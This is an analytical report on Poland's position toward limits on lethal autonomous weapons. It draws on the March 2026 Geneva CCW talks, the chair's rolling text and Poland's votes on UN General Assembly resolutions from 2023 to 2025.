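# Poland's position on limits to lethal autonomous weapons, March 2026

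## Autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks of 2026

In March 2026 the Polish daily *Rzeczpospolita* reported the view that limiting lethal autonomous weapons is not in Poland's interest. That month diplomats met in Geneva to work on draft prohibitions and rules for such weapons. The talks were open to the 128 states that belong to a UN weapons treaty and ran by consensus, so a single government could have stopped them. Only ten days of formal meetings remained.

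### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has switched it on. Some old weapons fit this description, such as the anti-vehicle mine, which a soldier arms and leaves behind, and which goes off when something presses the trigger. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counts mines among the most common weapons with autonomous functions and notes that such weapons do not need artificial intelligence.

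The newer example is the loitering munition, an armed drone that circles over an area and dives onto a target. UNODA describes it as waiting until either an operator on the ground or sensors on board have located something to attack. A person has picked the target in the first case and the drone in the second, but the two machines may look identical from outside. In New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (June 2026), a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry described a test two years earlier in which drones were set to destroy anything in a given area.

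States have never agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, mostly for the practical reason that any definition would include or exclude weapons that particular armies already own. Delegates spent most of the opening meeting, on 2 March, on this question. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that meeting, records 34 member states speaking on it, and Poland is not among them.

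The draft text described a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. Switzerland, Austria and several others wanted to drop the word "identify". Pakistan warned that engineers can load target profiles, such as heat shapes or image libraries, into a weapon in advance. A government could then claim that its weapon was not autonomous because people had done the identifying, even though the weapon selected and struck targets by itself. Canada wanted to keep the word. Its delegate argued that nobody can select an object without first identifying it, and that identification supports the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters.

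Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, had put "identify" back into the draft in December 2025 at the request of some delegations. To close the gap, he added a sentence saying that a system still counts as a LAWS if a human operator sets the parameters of the target. India feared that this sentence would cover fire-and-forget missiles, which home in on a target that a person has already chosen. Its delegate argued that a weapon has no real autonomy if setting the parameters amounts to fixing the target, but does if the operator only sets conditions and the weapon checks objects against them. The United States proposed a similar distinction, probably the clearest drawn that morning, which would exclude systems where the people planning and conducting the attack select the targets.

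States also disagreed over the word "lethal". Austria and New Zealand wanted to delete it because humanitarian law does not use the term and keeping it might exclude weapons that destroy equipment from the definition. Russia wanted a narrower definition and asked to replace "target" with "manpower".

Delegates also disagreed about whether LAWS should include older weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, the American delegate counted several kinds of system that states "have used in armed conflict for decades", among them air defences, loitering munitions and close-in weapons, the automatic guns with which ships shoot down incoming missiles. China wanted to leave out long-existing conventional weapons. Both positions protect existing arsenals, because a ban on all LAWS looks absurd if it covers a gun that navies have used for decades without legal dispute, and the gun's owners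 have to give up less if it doesn't. Norway replied, correctly, that the definition only sets out what the talks should consider and forbids nothing by itself, but the argument continued.

### The convention and what one state can do

The talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its bans and restrictions are in five protocols, which cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. Panama told the opening meeting that it wanted a sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons.

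Any member state can propose a protocol. The members then have to take it up at a conference, agree to negotiate, and adopt the finished text by consensus. The protocol binds only the states that consent to it, and it enters into force six months after the twentieth state consents. Even if the week of talks in March had gone perfectly, a binding rule on LAWS would still have required several more decisions. In *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters that the treaty's next Review Conference, on 16–20 November 2026, could decide to launch negotiations on a binding protocol.

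The Geneva talks take decisions by consensus, without a vote. The chair asks whether anyone objects and, if no one does, declares the matter decided. A single objection is enough to stop a decision. Russia used this on the first morning, before substantive talks began. Its delegate said Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only on the understanding that non-governmental groups kept to their field of competence and accused no state, and that otherwise the decision would be void. In den Bosch took note and moved on. Later in the same meeting, Portugal reminded everyone that "consensus is not a veto".

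An objector can get most of a text deleted just by threatening to block the final decision. At the closing meeting on 6 March (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026), Pakistan's delegate recalled that at one or two in the morning on the last night of the 2023 talks, the chair was asking delegations whether they could live with each passage, and they "ended up deleting almost everything from the report". Belgium feared a repeat and suggested a report that would preserve the draft without requiring every delegation to endorse every word.

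Varella (2026), in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line*, an account by a campaign group that follows the talks, reports that over 40 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft when the week began and over 70 when it ended. The later figure is more than half of the membership. That majority might have settled the matter in a body that votes, but under the consensus rule the other states were free to ignore it.

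The rule also affected the autumn talks. Euronews' *Rosja blokuje w ONZ rozmowy o regulacji autonomicznych „robotów zabójców”* (2026) reported in its headline on 20 November that Russia was blocking the UN talks. According to Nasz Dziennik's *ONZ* (2026), the conference agreed a day later to two years of further work but did not settle whether the result would be binding.

In den Bosch told Le Poidevin that without agreement some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty elsewhere. States did this with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. The usual argument against doing it again is that big military powers stayed outside that treaty.

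### The mandate and its calendar

The Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to every CCW member, did the drafting. In 2023 the members instructed it to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument", along with other possible measures, and to report to the 2026 Review Conference. In den Bosch noted in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a statement on the Dutch government's site Netherlands and You, that the Group had never before had a three-year mandate. Earlier mandates ran for one year, which left little time for anything except the report.

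The group met twice in 2024 and twice in 2025. UNODA's page for the 2026 meetings lists the last two sessions as 2–6 March and 31 August–4 September. Between the sessions, In den Bosch issued a new version of the draft on 5 June and a draft of the final report on 7 July. Russia had asked for the report by early June because its ministries needed time to agree on a position before the summer holidays.

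Under the mandate, the Group was to write the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". It was to work out the contents first and leave the form to others. The instrument could be a protocol that binds its members, a political declaration or a set of guidelines. This let governments that reject a treaty negotiate the wording without conceding that it would ever bind them.

Some of them wanted to keep the ambiguity. On 2 March Russia asked the chair, In den Bosch, to delete the words "for the purpose of these elements of an instrument" from the definition, arguing that they prejudged the result and ignored the "other possible measures" in the mandate. In den Bosch said that a legally binding instrument went beyond what the Group could decide. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for one by 2026, but In den Bosch told Le Poidevin that this deadline would realistically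 be missed. At the close of the March session he added that he did not plan to include recommendations on the next steps in the report.

No delegation in Geneva had to accept or refuse a treaty that week. A delegation could praise the draft in March and oppose a binding protocol in November without contradicting itself, so its March statements are not conclusive evidence of its government's position.

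### The draft on the table

Delegates worked from the "rolling text", the chair's draft, which he revised after each round of talks. In a later United Nations transcript, he recalled first proposing it in 2024 as a synthesis of what states had put forward. The version for March, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is dated 18 December 2025 and has five parts, which delegates called boxes. According to its opening lines, the Group had "provisionally found consensus" on the wording. The United States delegate disputed this on the first morning, saying that the text was the chair's proposal and reflected no provisional consensus.

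Box I contains the definition, labelled a "characterisation" because states may still change it. A closing clause leaves open the possibility of excluding certain types of systems later.

Box II deals with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. That law applies in full to the development and use of LAWS, and its duties fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The chair said on 6 March that this part had broad support.

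Box III sets out the limits. Its first paragraphs prohibit the use of LAWS that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or for any other reason cannot comply with humanitarian law. They also prohibit the use of LAWS whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires, and any attack on civilians. Most of this repeats duties that armies already have. A weapon that nobody can use lawfully is already unlawful, so a state that takes humanitarian law seriously would give up little by agreeing to these paragraphs.

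Under a further paragraph, states are to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with the law, but may keep a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, recorded objections to this exception at an online consultation in January. The chair said he had taken it from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Critics replied that he had left out the reporting and transparency duties that go with it.

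The second half of Box III concerns human judgement and control, and here the draft goes further than existing treaties. States need "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over LAWS, and the text lists how they should ensure it:

- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the system can carry out by itself;
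- no significant change to the mission parameters without human intervention, including change through machine learning;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself;
- a defined perimeter, and use against military objects only.

This list uses "should", while the paragraphs on prohibited weapons use "shall" or "is prohibited", and much of the delegations' dispute was over this difference. Varella reported that the American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, which many others rejected as too weak to protect civilians. Some delegations also objected that such terms do not appear in existing humanitarian law. Pakistan thought this was the wrong measure and asked whether the safeguards would address the problems of this century.

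Box IV covers a weapon's life before and after deployment. States should review the weapon's legality, test it in realistic conditions, train its users, and reduce both bias in its data and operators' tendency to trust machines too readily. Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign against autonomous weapons, asked in its statement *Box IV* (2026) for these recommendations to become requirements.

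Box V is about accountability. States and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about LAWS because they cannot transfer responsibility to machines. States must also have ways to investigate incidents that may have been unlawful.

The chair handed out revised versions of the first three boxes on the Wednesday night of the session. By Friday he thought the definition was approaching a compromise and saw "converging ideas" on human involvement. That morning Austria spoke of a breakthrough on one of the key issues. Neither claimed the Group had reached consensus.

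### A ban, two tiers, or the law as it stands

Governments have three broad choices: ban LAWS outright, ban those that no one can use lawfully and regulate the rest, or add no new rules and rely on existing humanitarian law. Diplomats call the second option the two-tier approach, and the rolling text follows it. In March, Sri Lanka spoke of a binding instrument to prohibit LAWS, Switzerland and the states that wanted to negotiate from the rolling text backed the two-tier approach, and Russia and the United States argued that existing law suffices.

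An outright ban would stop any army from using a drone that circles over a front line and picks its own target. The two-tier approach would allow an army to use one if it could foresee and limit the effects, and the army should then restrict where and for how long the drone operates and keep some means of switching it off. Under existing law alone, the commander still has to distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid disproportionate harm, but each government decides for itself how much human control that requires.

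The word "ban" is misleading in this debate. According to UNODA, Guterres proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulating all others. This is the two-tier approach, although his description of autonomous weapons as "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" sounds like the first option. A ban on everything in Box I would include the air defences on the American list, which few governments would agree to give up.

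The case for relying on existing law is stronger than campaigners tend to acknowledge, because much of Box III restates that law. France replied on 2 March that states wrote it before anyone had conceived of autonomous weapons, so they need to spell out how it applies. Its ambassador said the aim was not to revolutionise the conduct of hostilities. In the United Nations transcript of the closing meeting, Belgium said that military commanders want a clear framework because they will be held responsible if something goes wrong, and that arms manufacturers and developers want guidance on their legal risks for the same reason.

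Accepting the two tiers does not settle their legal form, because a government can support them as guidelines and reject the same text as a treaty. The American delegation came to Geneva with five amendments to the first paragraph of the definition alone and said it wanted the Group to succeed, but the United States still opposed any new binding instrument.

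## The March 2026 report in Rzeczpospolita and Poland's statements in Geneva

Poland's position is much harder to document than the American one, which the US delegation read out in the meeting room. No known statement by the Polish delegation in March confirms or contradicts the view in *Rzeczpospolita* that limits are not in Poland's interest.

The article's author, exact date, format and reasoning are unclear, so the claim counts only as a view that the newspaper reported. A minister, a general, an arms manufacturer or a columnist might hold that view, and only a minister could commit the government to it.

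### How much the newspaper's claim can mean

"Not in Poland's interest" is a weaker claim than "Poland opposes". Governments often accept rules that disadvantage them in some way, because they expect the rules to restrain a rival too or because they want something from other states in return.

The claim also does not specify which limits are meant, and those discussed in Geneva differed considerably in how much they would restrict Poland's army. The paragraphs in which the GGE on LAWS restates humanitarian law would add no new restrictions. Limits on how long a weapon may operate, over what area and against which targets would restrict drones that hunt on their own, which an army may want if it expects to lose radio contact with them.

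The 128 states include Poland itself, and also Russia, India and the United States, all of which disputed parts of the draft. Poland therefore did not stand alone against the rest of the world, though the claim can give that impression beside the figure of 128. Le Poidevin reported that the text they were discussing was non-binding.

The same newspaper's later coverage gives another reason for caution. The title of Rzeczpospolita's *Roboty zabijające będą mogły działać tylko według zasad opracowanych na forum ONZ* (2026), an agency story from November, means that killer robots will be able to operate only under rules drawn up at the UN. The headline on the page itself says only that states agree to draw up rules, and the opening lines add that nobody had settled whether the result would be binding. Anyone who read only the title would misunderstand the story. The March claim is also known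 only from a single line, and the article behind it may be more careful too.

### The Polish delegation in the meeting room

The March session had ten formal meetings. Poland did not speak in Monday morning's debate on the definition or at the last meeting, on Friday afternoon, when In den Bosch asked for views on the final report. According to the United Nations transcript, ten states spoke at the Friday afternoon meeting: Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Austria, Belgium, Pakistan, Cameroon, Australia, Canada and Brazil.

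Little can be concluded from Poland's absence from the speakers at the first and last meetings. On Monday morning 34 states spoke and 94 members did not, and on Friday afternoon 118 did not. The first meeting dealt with the definition and the last with the layout and timing of a report. According to Varella, delegations read through the whole draft between Monday and Wednesday, then discussed the revised definition on Thursday morning and the revised Box III on Thursday afternoon and Friday morning. Box III sets out the limits, so a government worried about its drones had most reason to speak when it was discussed, between the first and last meetings, and Poland may have spoken then.

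Some of the negotiations left no public record. In den Bosch scheduled informal meetings from seven to nine on Tuesday and Thursday evenings, and Varella notes that civil society groups were not present. On Friday France said it was encouraged by the spirit of compromise it had seen at the meeting the night before. The chair had also consulted member states online on 26 and 30 January, and he regularly met delegations individually between sessions. Poland may or may not have raised objections on these occasions.

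The written documents don't help much either. UNODA lists five working papers for the two sessions of 2026. One is the chair's summary of the March session, and the others come from Egypt, Türkiye, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Human Flag Association. Poland submitted none, but only two of the 128 governments submitted one in their own name. The statements posted online are an even poorer guide. In den Bosch told delegations on the first morning that the UN would post a statement only if the delegation sent it in, so a delegation could speak at length without having a statement on the website.

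Varella's account does not mention Poland, but it names only three delegations (the United States, Pakistan and Belgium).

Her account and the UN transcripts agree where they overlap. In both, for example, Belgium warns against a "consensus spree" of deletions. But the transcripts are automatic and get some words wrong. Belgium appears to call for an instrument on "legal autonomous weapons systems" in the closing meeting, and Italy's delegate defines a "level autonomous weapon system" in the opening one. Both delegates surely said "lethal". The transcripts are fairly reliable evidence of who spoke, since the chair names the speakers when he gives them the floor and again when he thanks them. They are much less reliable for proposals that depend on one word, as many did that week, so any Polish amendment in the other eight meetings would need checking against a written statement or the recording.

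### Reading silence under the consensus rule

Because the Group decides without a vote, silence can be taken as agreement. In den Bosch told the opening meeting that where delegations had no concerns or red lines, the Group might conclude that it provisionally agreed on that part of the text. A government that could not accept a paragraph therefore had a reason to say so. Switzerland's delegate asked the others not to take his silence on a paragraph as a lack of support.

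By that logic, Poland's silence at the first meeting is weak evidence that it accepts the definition. It is only weak because the chair also repeated the standard condition that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", so a state could save an objection for the autumn without losing anything.

There are also more ordinary explanations. In den Bosch told delegates on Friday that what others had already said "does not have to be said by everyone". He also acknowledged that in many capitals several ministries would have to coordinate before they could take a position on the final report. A delegation without agreed instructions has good reason to keep quiet. It is unknown which of these explanations, if any, fits Poland.

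### The joint statement by 42 states

A better test of a government's position would be whether it signed the joint statement that Ireland, Panama, Brazil and Switzerland mentioned on the first morning. According to the United Nations transcript, Brazil drafted the statement with Ireland, Norway and Switzerland and circulated it in November 2025, and 42 states signed it. The statement called the rolling text a "sufficient basis for the negotiation of an instrument". The four delegations that mentioned it did not read out the signatories' names, and it is not established whether Poland signed.

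Even if a complete list of signatories included Poland, it would show only that Poland was willing to negotiate from the text, not what outcome it wanted. The signatories were judging the draft as it stood in November. Brazil extended that judgement to the December version, but said it did so in its national capacity. The word "instrument" is as open here as in the Group's mandate, and the co-signatories may not all have shared Panama's wish for a sixth protocol.

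A missing signature would show even less. By Varella's count, over 70 states, including a group of African states, were ready to negotiate by the end of the week, which leaves up to 57 other members. These include governments that reject a new treaty, such as the United States, but very probably also some that were undecided or had paid the matter little attention. Being one of the 57 would not by itself make Poland an opponent.

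### A ban, a treaty, particular wording or all limits

The claim that a country "opposes limits on killer robots" may mean any of four things, and the evidence from March differs for each.

A total ban on autonomous weapons would be the easiest limit to oppose, since hardly anybody was asking for one. Most governments at the talks objected to a total ban, including many that want a treaty. No Polish objection to one is on record at the opening or closing meeting, and such an objection would reveal little about Poland's position.

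No delegation had to take a position on a binding treaty in March, and states have less reason to fight a protocol because it binds only those that consent to it. A government that believes limits would harm its army can let others negotiate, decline to join, and keep its weapons without losing goodwill by blocking them. If Poland's delegation is quiet, its government might therefore support the treaty or might have already decided to stay out of it.

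Objections to wording are the easiest to recognise, because a delegation has to propose something. The American amendments of 2 March are a good example of how it works:

- The draft spoke of weapons and technology that are "functionally integrated". The United States feared that this could take in communication systems or GPS satellites that merely support a weapon, and proposed a narrower phrase.
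- It wanted to add "by their design or intended use", so that a weapon built for another purpose would still count if an army meant to use it autonomously.
- It wanted "with lethal force" after "engage a target", since the word "lethal" stood in the name of the weapon but not in the description.
- It wanted "personnel" in place of "human operator", because no humanitarian treaty uses that phrase and it implies that some operators are not human.

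Each of these changes would affect which weapons the limits cover, but none rejects limits. Cuba, by contrast, asked the Group to include semi-autonomous weapons, in which an operator supervises the selection and attack of targets. That would bring in many systems the draft does not cover. France was content with the text as it stood, on the understanding that it excludes munitions whose target a person has selected.

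The last clause of the definition, which lets states exclude certain types of system later, is probably the most useful passage for a government that wants to protect one particular weapon. The government can support a treaty and still try to keep its own drones out of it. Sweden drew attention to the clause on Monday. Italy wanted to leave any exclusions to the future negotiation, and the United States asked for the words "or inclusion", so that states could add categories as well as remove them. If Poland had an interest in the definition, this clause was an obvious place to defend it, but Poland did not speak up at the opening meeting.

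There is no evidence from the delegation that Poland opposes all limits. That would also be an odd position, because it would mean rejecting the sentence in the draft that makes the use of LAWS subject to humanitarian law. Neither Russia nor the United States went that far. They argued that existing law is enough, which assumes that the limits already in that law apply.

Before the session, the chair had made that argument easier to spot by moving human judgement and control from Box II, on existing law, to Box III, on duties specific to LAWS. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, from the disarmament group for which Varella works, lists this among the changes the chair made in December. A government that accepted Box II but resisted Box III would now make its position fairly clear. In Poland, the nearest thing to such a view came from outside the government. *Regulation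 of Autonomous Weapons Faces Challenges* (2023), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), a Warsaw think tank, described a ban as unlikely and advised states to confirm how existing law applies.

### What Polish officials said outside Geneva

Polish ministers must answer written questions from members of parliament, and these answers are often the best source for a policy that a government has not announced. Five days before the Geneva session opened, the defence ministry's secretary of state signed a reply on the minister's behalf on a closely related subject (Bejda, 2026). The deputy Andrzej Śliwka had asked how the army's inspectorate for unmanned weapons was working and how fast the armed forces were introducing drones and defences against them.

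The deputy asked why drones are arriving slowly, not whether the ministry would accept a rule on what they may do on their own. Procurement does have some bearing on limits, because an army settles many of the practical details of human control when it buys a weapon. In its notice for a side event at the March session, reproduced by UNODA, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute says that armies specify how people and machines interact and carry out legal reviews during procurement. No 2026 answer from the defence or foreign ministry on whether it would accept such a rule has come to light, and perhaps no deputy asked for one.

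President Karol Nawrocki has called for rules on artificial intelligence in general, rather than autonomous weapons specifically. In *AI could help Poland fend off Russian cyber-attacks, Nawrocki says*, a report by the Polish state news agency PAP, he calls AI a possible "shield" on the cyber battlefield and says that it must be regulated. He wants the UN Security Council to take the lead in writing guidelines in line with human ethics and international law.

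This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Poland's leaders reject international rules on principle. It does not show what Nawrocki thinks of autonomous weapons, and under the Polish constitution the government conducts foreign policy, even though the president is head of state and supreme commander of the armed forces. His choice of the Security Council is also odd, given that Poland's main worry is Russia. Russia could veto binding rules there, just as it could block a protocol negotiated in Geneva.

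## Poland's proposals and votes at the UN

Poland's votes in New York are a better guide to its position than its delegation's statements in Geneva. The UN General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons each autumn from 2023 to 2025. Poland did not oppose the resolution or abstain when a committee first voted on it in 2023. It abstained in 2024, along with four other EU members, and was the only EU member to abstain in the 2025 committee vote. We found no Polish explanation of these votes, so we can only infer the reasons.

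### Few words in Geneva

The members of the CCW first met to discuss autonomous weapons in May 2014. Later that year, *Remote and Autonomous*, a paper for PISM (Radziejowska 2014), noted that only the United States and the United Kingdom had published positions on the subject. Poland therefore had no public position at that time, though drones were among the main priorities of its armed forces' modernisation plan for 2013–2022.

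Radziejowska's paper is the earliest Polish treatment of human control that bears on these talks, though she did not speak for the government. She sorted weapons by the operator's role. With a system "in the loop", a person selects the targets. With one "on the loop", the machine can act by itself, but a person can stop it. A system "out of the loop" selects and attacks targets without a person choosing them or being able to intervene. She thought that machines of the day could not make the judgements that humanitarian law requires, such as weighing a military advantage against the number of civilians an attack would kill. She nevertheless advised against a ban and wanted states to settle the minimum level of human supervision first.

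Radziejowska also wanted common standards for legal reviews, and saw them as a realistic alternative to a total ban. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to check whether a new weapon is lawful while it is studying, developing or acquiring it. States differed in how they did this and how much they disclosed.

One argument in her paper is that humanitarian law, usually assumed only to restrain these weapons, could also require their use. An army must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, so if a machine had proved more precise than human soldiers, one could argue that a commander was obliged to use it. A ban would then conflict with that obligation. The argument depends on proof of greater precision, which nobody had in 2014.

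The Polish delegation itself rarely spoke. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) lists Poland as a speaker only once in the September and December sessions, on 3 December. Bulgaria, also on NATO's eastern flank, spoke on five different days. The lists don't record what the Polish delegate said, and no text of an early Polish statement on human control is known. Poland's absence from the speakers at two meetings in March 2026 still seems less significant given that its delegation was already quiet in 2021, when there was no draft to object to.

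### The draft articles of 2023

In 2023 Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* in Geneva. The same six states had proposed *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* in 2022. Neither document names Poland as a sponsor. Poland may have added its name to a later version of the articles, but this is unconfirmed, so they cannot count as a Polish proposal. They are relevant here because, among the proposals from Poland's allies, they were the most developed alternative to a ban.

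According to Article 36 (2023), a British group that campaigns on weapons, the sponsors' definition covered weapons that need nothing more from a person, after someone has switched them on, to "identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force". The wording closely follows a 2012 American defence directive but adds "identify" and "with lethal force". Article 36 objected to "lethal" because death is a possible result of using a weapon, not a feature of the weapon. The American amendment of March 2026 on lethal force would have restored the 2023 wording.

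The sponsors described their text as prohibitions and other regulatory measures "on the basis of international humanitarian law". The United States later explained this phrase in a submission to the UN Secretary-General. It said that existing law already provides the prohibitions and regulations, and that states should set out specifically how those rules apply to autonomous weapons and how armies can comply with them.

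Radziejowska's account of the law shows what such a text has to work with:

- Distinction: a weapon is unlawful if its nature makes its attacks indiscriminate even when a soldier aims it at a specific military objective, and an army must at all times tell civilians from fighters.
- Unnecessary suffering: a weapon that causes more injury than its military purpose requires is unlawful whoever operates it.
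- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage that the attacker expects.
- Precautions: the attacker must choose means that avoid or reduce harm to civilians, so far as that is feasible.

Only the rules on a weapon's nature can make it unlawful in every circumstance. Whether it breaks the other rules depends on the attack. A drone that searches for armoured vehicles might be lawful over an empty stretch of front and unlawful over a town full of lorries and buses, even with the same software.

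This is the main difference from a new ban, which would cover any machine that selects its own targets. An army could use many such machines without breaking its existing duties.

The approach also does not include the limits on time, area and targets in Box III of the rolling text. A government could accept every rule listed above and still argue that humanitarian law sets no general time limit for a drone.

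Restating existing law would have some use, though critics can fairly say that it changes little. Two armies may agree that an attack must be proportionate but disagree about whether a commander can judge proportionality an hour before the drone finds a target. A common answer would make later excuses harder. Radziejowska noted in 2014 that common review standards were missing, and legal articles could supply them.

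### PISM's assessment of June 2023

PISM's short analysis of 13 June 2023 is the clearest description of Poland's position from that period. PISM divided the states that opposed a ban into two groups. The first, which included Australia, Israel, Russia and the United Kingdom, saw no need for further regulation. The second preferred to define basic standards, and PISM named Poland in a parenthesis as part of this group.

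PISM mentioned three forms the basic standards could take: a protocol to the CCW, a non-binding political declaration (which it associated with France and Germany), and a code of conduct (which it associated with the United States). The position it attributed to Poland therefore left room for a binding treaty. PISM cited no Polish document for that position, so its analysis is an informed account from Warsaw but can't substitute for a government statement.

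The two groups were also less distinct than they look. Australia and the United Kingdom, which PISM listed as seeing no need for regulation, sponsored the draft articles that year. They presumably did not consider setting out existing law to be regulation.

PISM described Poland as potentially more vulnerable to the use of autonomous weapons because it is on the eastern flank, and concluded that clearing up legal uncertainties would be a step forward. This reasoning treats Poland as a likely target of the weapons. The view reported by *Rzeczpospolita* in 2026 makes more sense if Poland is seen as a user of them. Poland can be both, and the two roles favor opposite policies.

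The analysis is now out of date. PISM wrote that the Geneva talks had been stalled for several years and that Russia had been deliberately blocking them since 2022. It therefore advised first promoting a common reading of the law among European and transatlantic allies. Within months, the CCW's members gave the Group its three-year mandate and the General Assembly took up the subject. PISM had described France, Germany, the United States and Poland as all favouring basic standards, but by November 2025 they had split over that year's resolution, with France and Germany voting for it, the United States voting against it and Poland abstaining.

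### Three resolutions

Every UN member can vote on each resolution twice, in the autumn in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, and in December in the full Assembly. The resolutions are not binding, so a government can use its vote to register an opinion with few consequences. The Polish civic group Instytut Spraw Obywatelskich wrote in *The United Nations vote against robots* that the 2023 vote was merely a barometer of countries' attitudes. The group said it was the only Polish member of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, which suggests that the government faced little organised pressure at home to explain itself.

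The table gives totals in the order for, against, abstaining.

| Resolution | First Committee | General Assembly | Poland | Other European states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164–5–8 | 152 in favour | Neither against nor abstaining in the committee | In the committee, Russia and Belarus against; Türkiye abstained |
| 79/62 (2024) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Abstained in the Assembly | In the Assembly, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Türkiye and Ukraine abstained; Russia and Belarus against; 22 EU members in favour |
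| 80/57 (2025) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Abstained in the committee | In the committee, all 26 other EU members in favour; Türkiye abstained; Russia and Belarus against; no recorded vote by Ukraine |

The record of Poland's votes is incomplete. For 2023, the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) names only the states that voted against or abstained. Poland is not among them, and only 16 of the 193 members did not vote, so it very probably voted in favour. The General Assembly total for that year comes from a web post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, not from a UN roll call. For December 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives totals but does not list how each state voted, so Poland's abstention is certain only for the committee stage. No Polish vote on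 any resolution of autumn 2026 has been confirmed.

In the 2023 resolution, the Assembly expressed concern about an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The American delegate supported the resolution but warned against any parallel process that would undermine the Geneva group. Russia voted against it. The Russian delegate argued that international law already applied in full to the weapons and that they could make fewer errors than a human operator, and said Russia opposed both a binding instrument and a moratorium.

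Poland did not respond to the invitation to submit its views for the UN Secretary-General's 2024 report. The report's table of contents lists no reply from Poland.

Poland did not sponsor the resolutions either. The title page of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists ten EU members among the sponsors of the 2023 draft, including Germany, Italy and Hungary. When Austria tabled the 2025 draft, its only EU sponsors were Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Malta. Poland was therefore not the only EU member that did not sponsor it, and those that had sponsored only the 2023 draft still voted in favour.

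Poland's vote changed in 2024. The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) shows Poland among five EU members that abstained, all on the eastern flank. Bordering Russia or Ukraine was evidently not enough to produce an abstention, since Finland and Norway, which border Russia, voted in favour, as did Slovakia and Hungary, which border Ukraine.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania, which had abstained with Poland in 2024, all voted for the 2025 resolution on 6 November. The United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution, voted against. Poland abstained again, this time with Argentina, Burundi, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

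### What Poland accepted in 2025

The committee also voted separately on several paragraphs of the 2025 draft. These votes, recorded in the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), make it less clear that Poland is the EU's most reluctant member.

Poland voted for operative paragraph 1, which passed by 142 votes to none with 10 abstentions. It also voted for paragraph 3, which the United States and Russia opposed, while Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Japan and the Republic of Korea abstained. That vote put Poland closer to the campaigners' side than some of its neighbours were. Poland joined Latvia, Lithuania and Romania in abstaining on a paragraph of the preamble, which only the United States voted against.

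Poland was the only EU member not to support paragraph 4, which the committee kept by 140 votes to 4 with 8 abstentions. Latvia, Lithuania and Romania had doubts about two other paragraphs, but they supported this one and then voted for the whole resolution. Poland's abstention on the whole resolution was therefore probably related to paragraph 4, or to a passage on which nobody requested a separate vote.

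Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that the Assembly noted the Secretary-General's calls for a legally binding instrument and called on CCW members to work towards completing the Geneva group's text "with a view to future negotiation". The Assembly also encouraged states to hold further exchanges, but did not specify where. A government worried about a treaty might object to the wording on negotiation, while one worried about rival forums might object to exchanges with no specified venue. It is not known whether either provision troubled Poland.

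### Possible reasons for abstaining

Deference to the United States, on which Poland relies for protection, does not explain Poland's votes. In 2024 the United States supported the resolution on lethal autonomous weapons and Poland abstained. In 2025 the committee adopted a separate resolution on AI in the military domain by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Poland and every other EU member voted in favour, while the United States voted against. Poland also voted for at least ten paragraphs of that text, several of which the United States opposed.

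Another explanation is that Poland wanted to keep the subject in Geneva, where its military allies take part and no majority can outvote them. This fits 2024 quite well, because the Assembly's resolution that year mandated consultations in New York, a step towards the parallel process the Americans had warned about. Stop Killer Robots counted 96 states at the consultations, which took place in May 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists no national statement by Poland. The EU spoke for its members, and Australia spoke for a group whose members the list does not name.

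The same explanation is much weaker for 2025. Austria and its co-sponsors did not ask for another round of consultations and directed their main request to the Geneva group. The Baltic states and Romania switched to voting in favour that year, and Poland could have done the same if the New York consultations had been its only objection.

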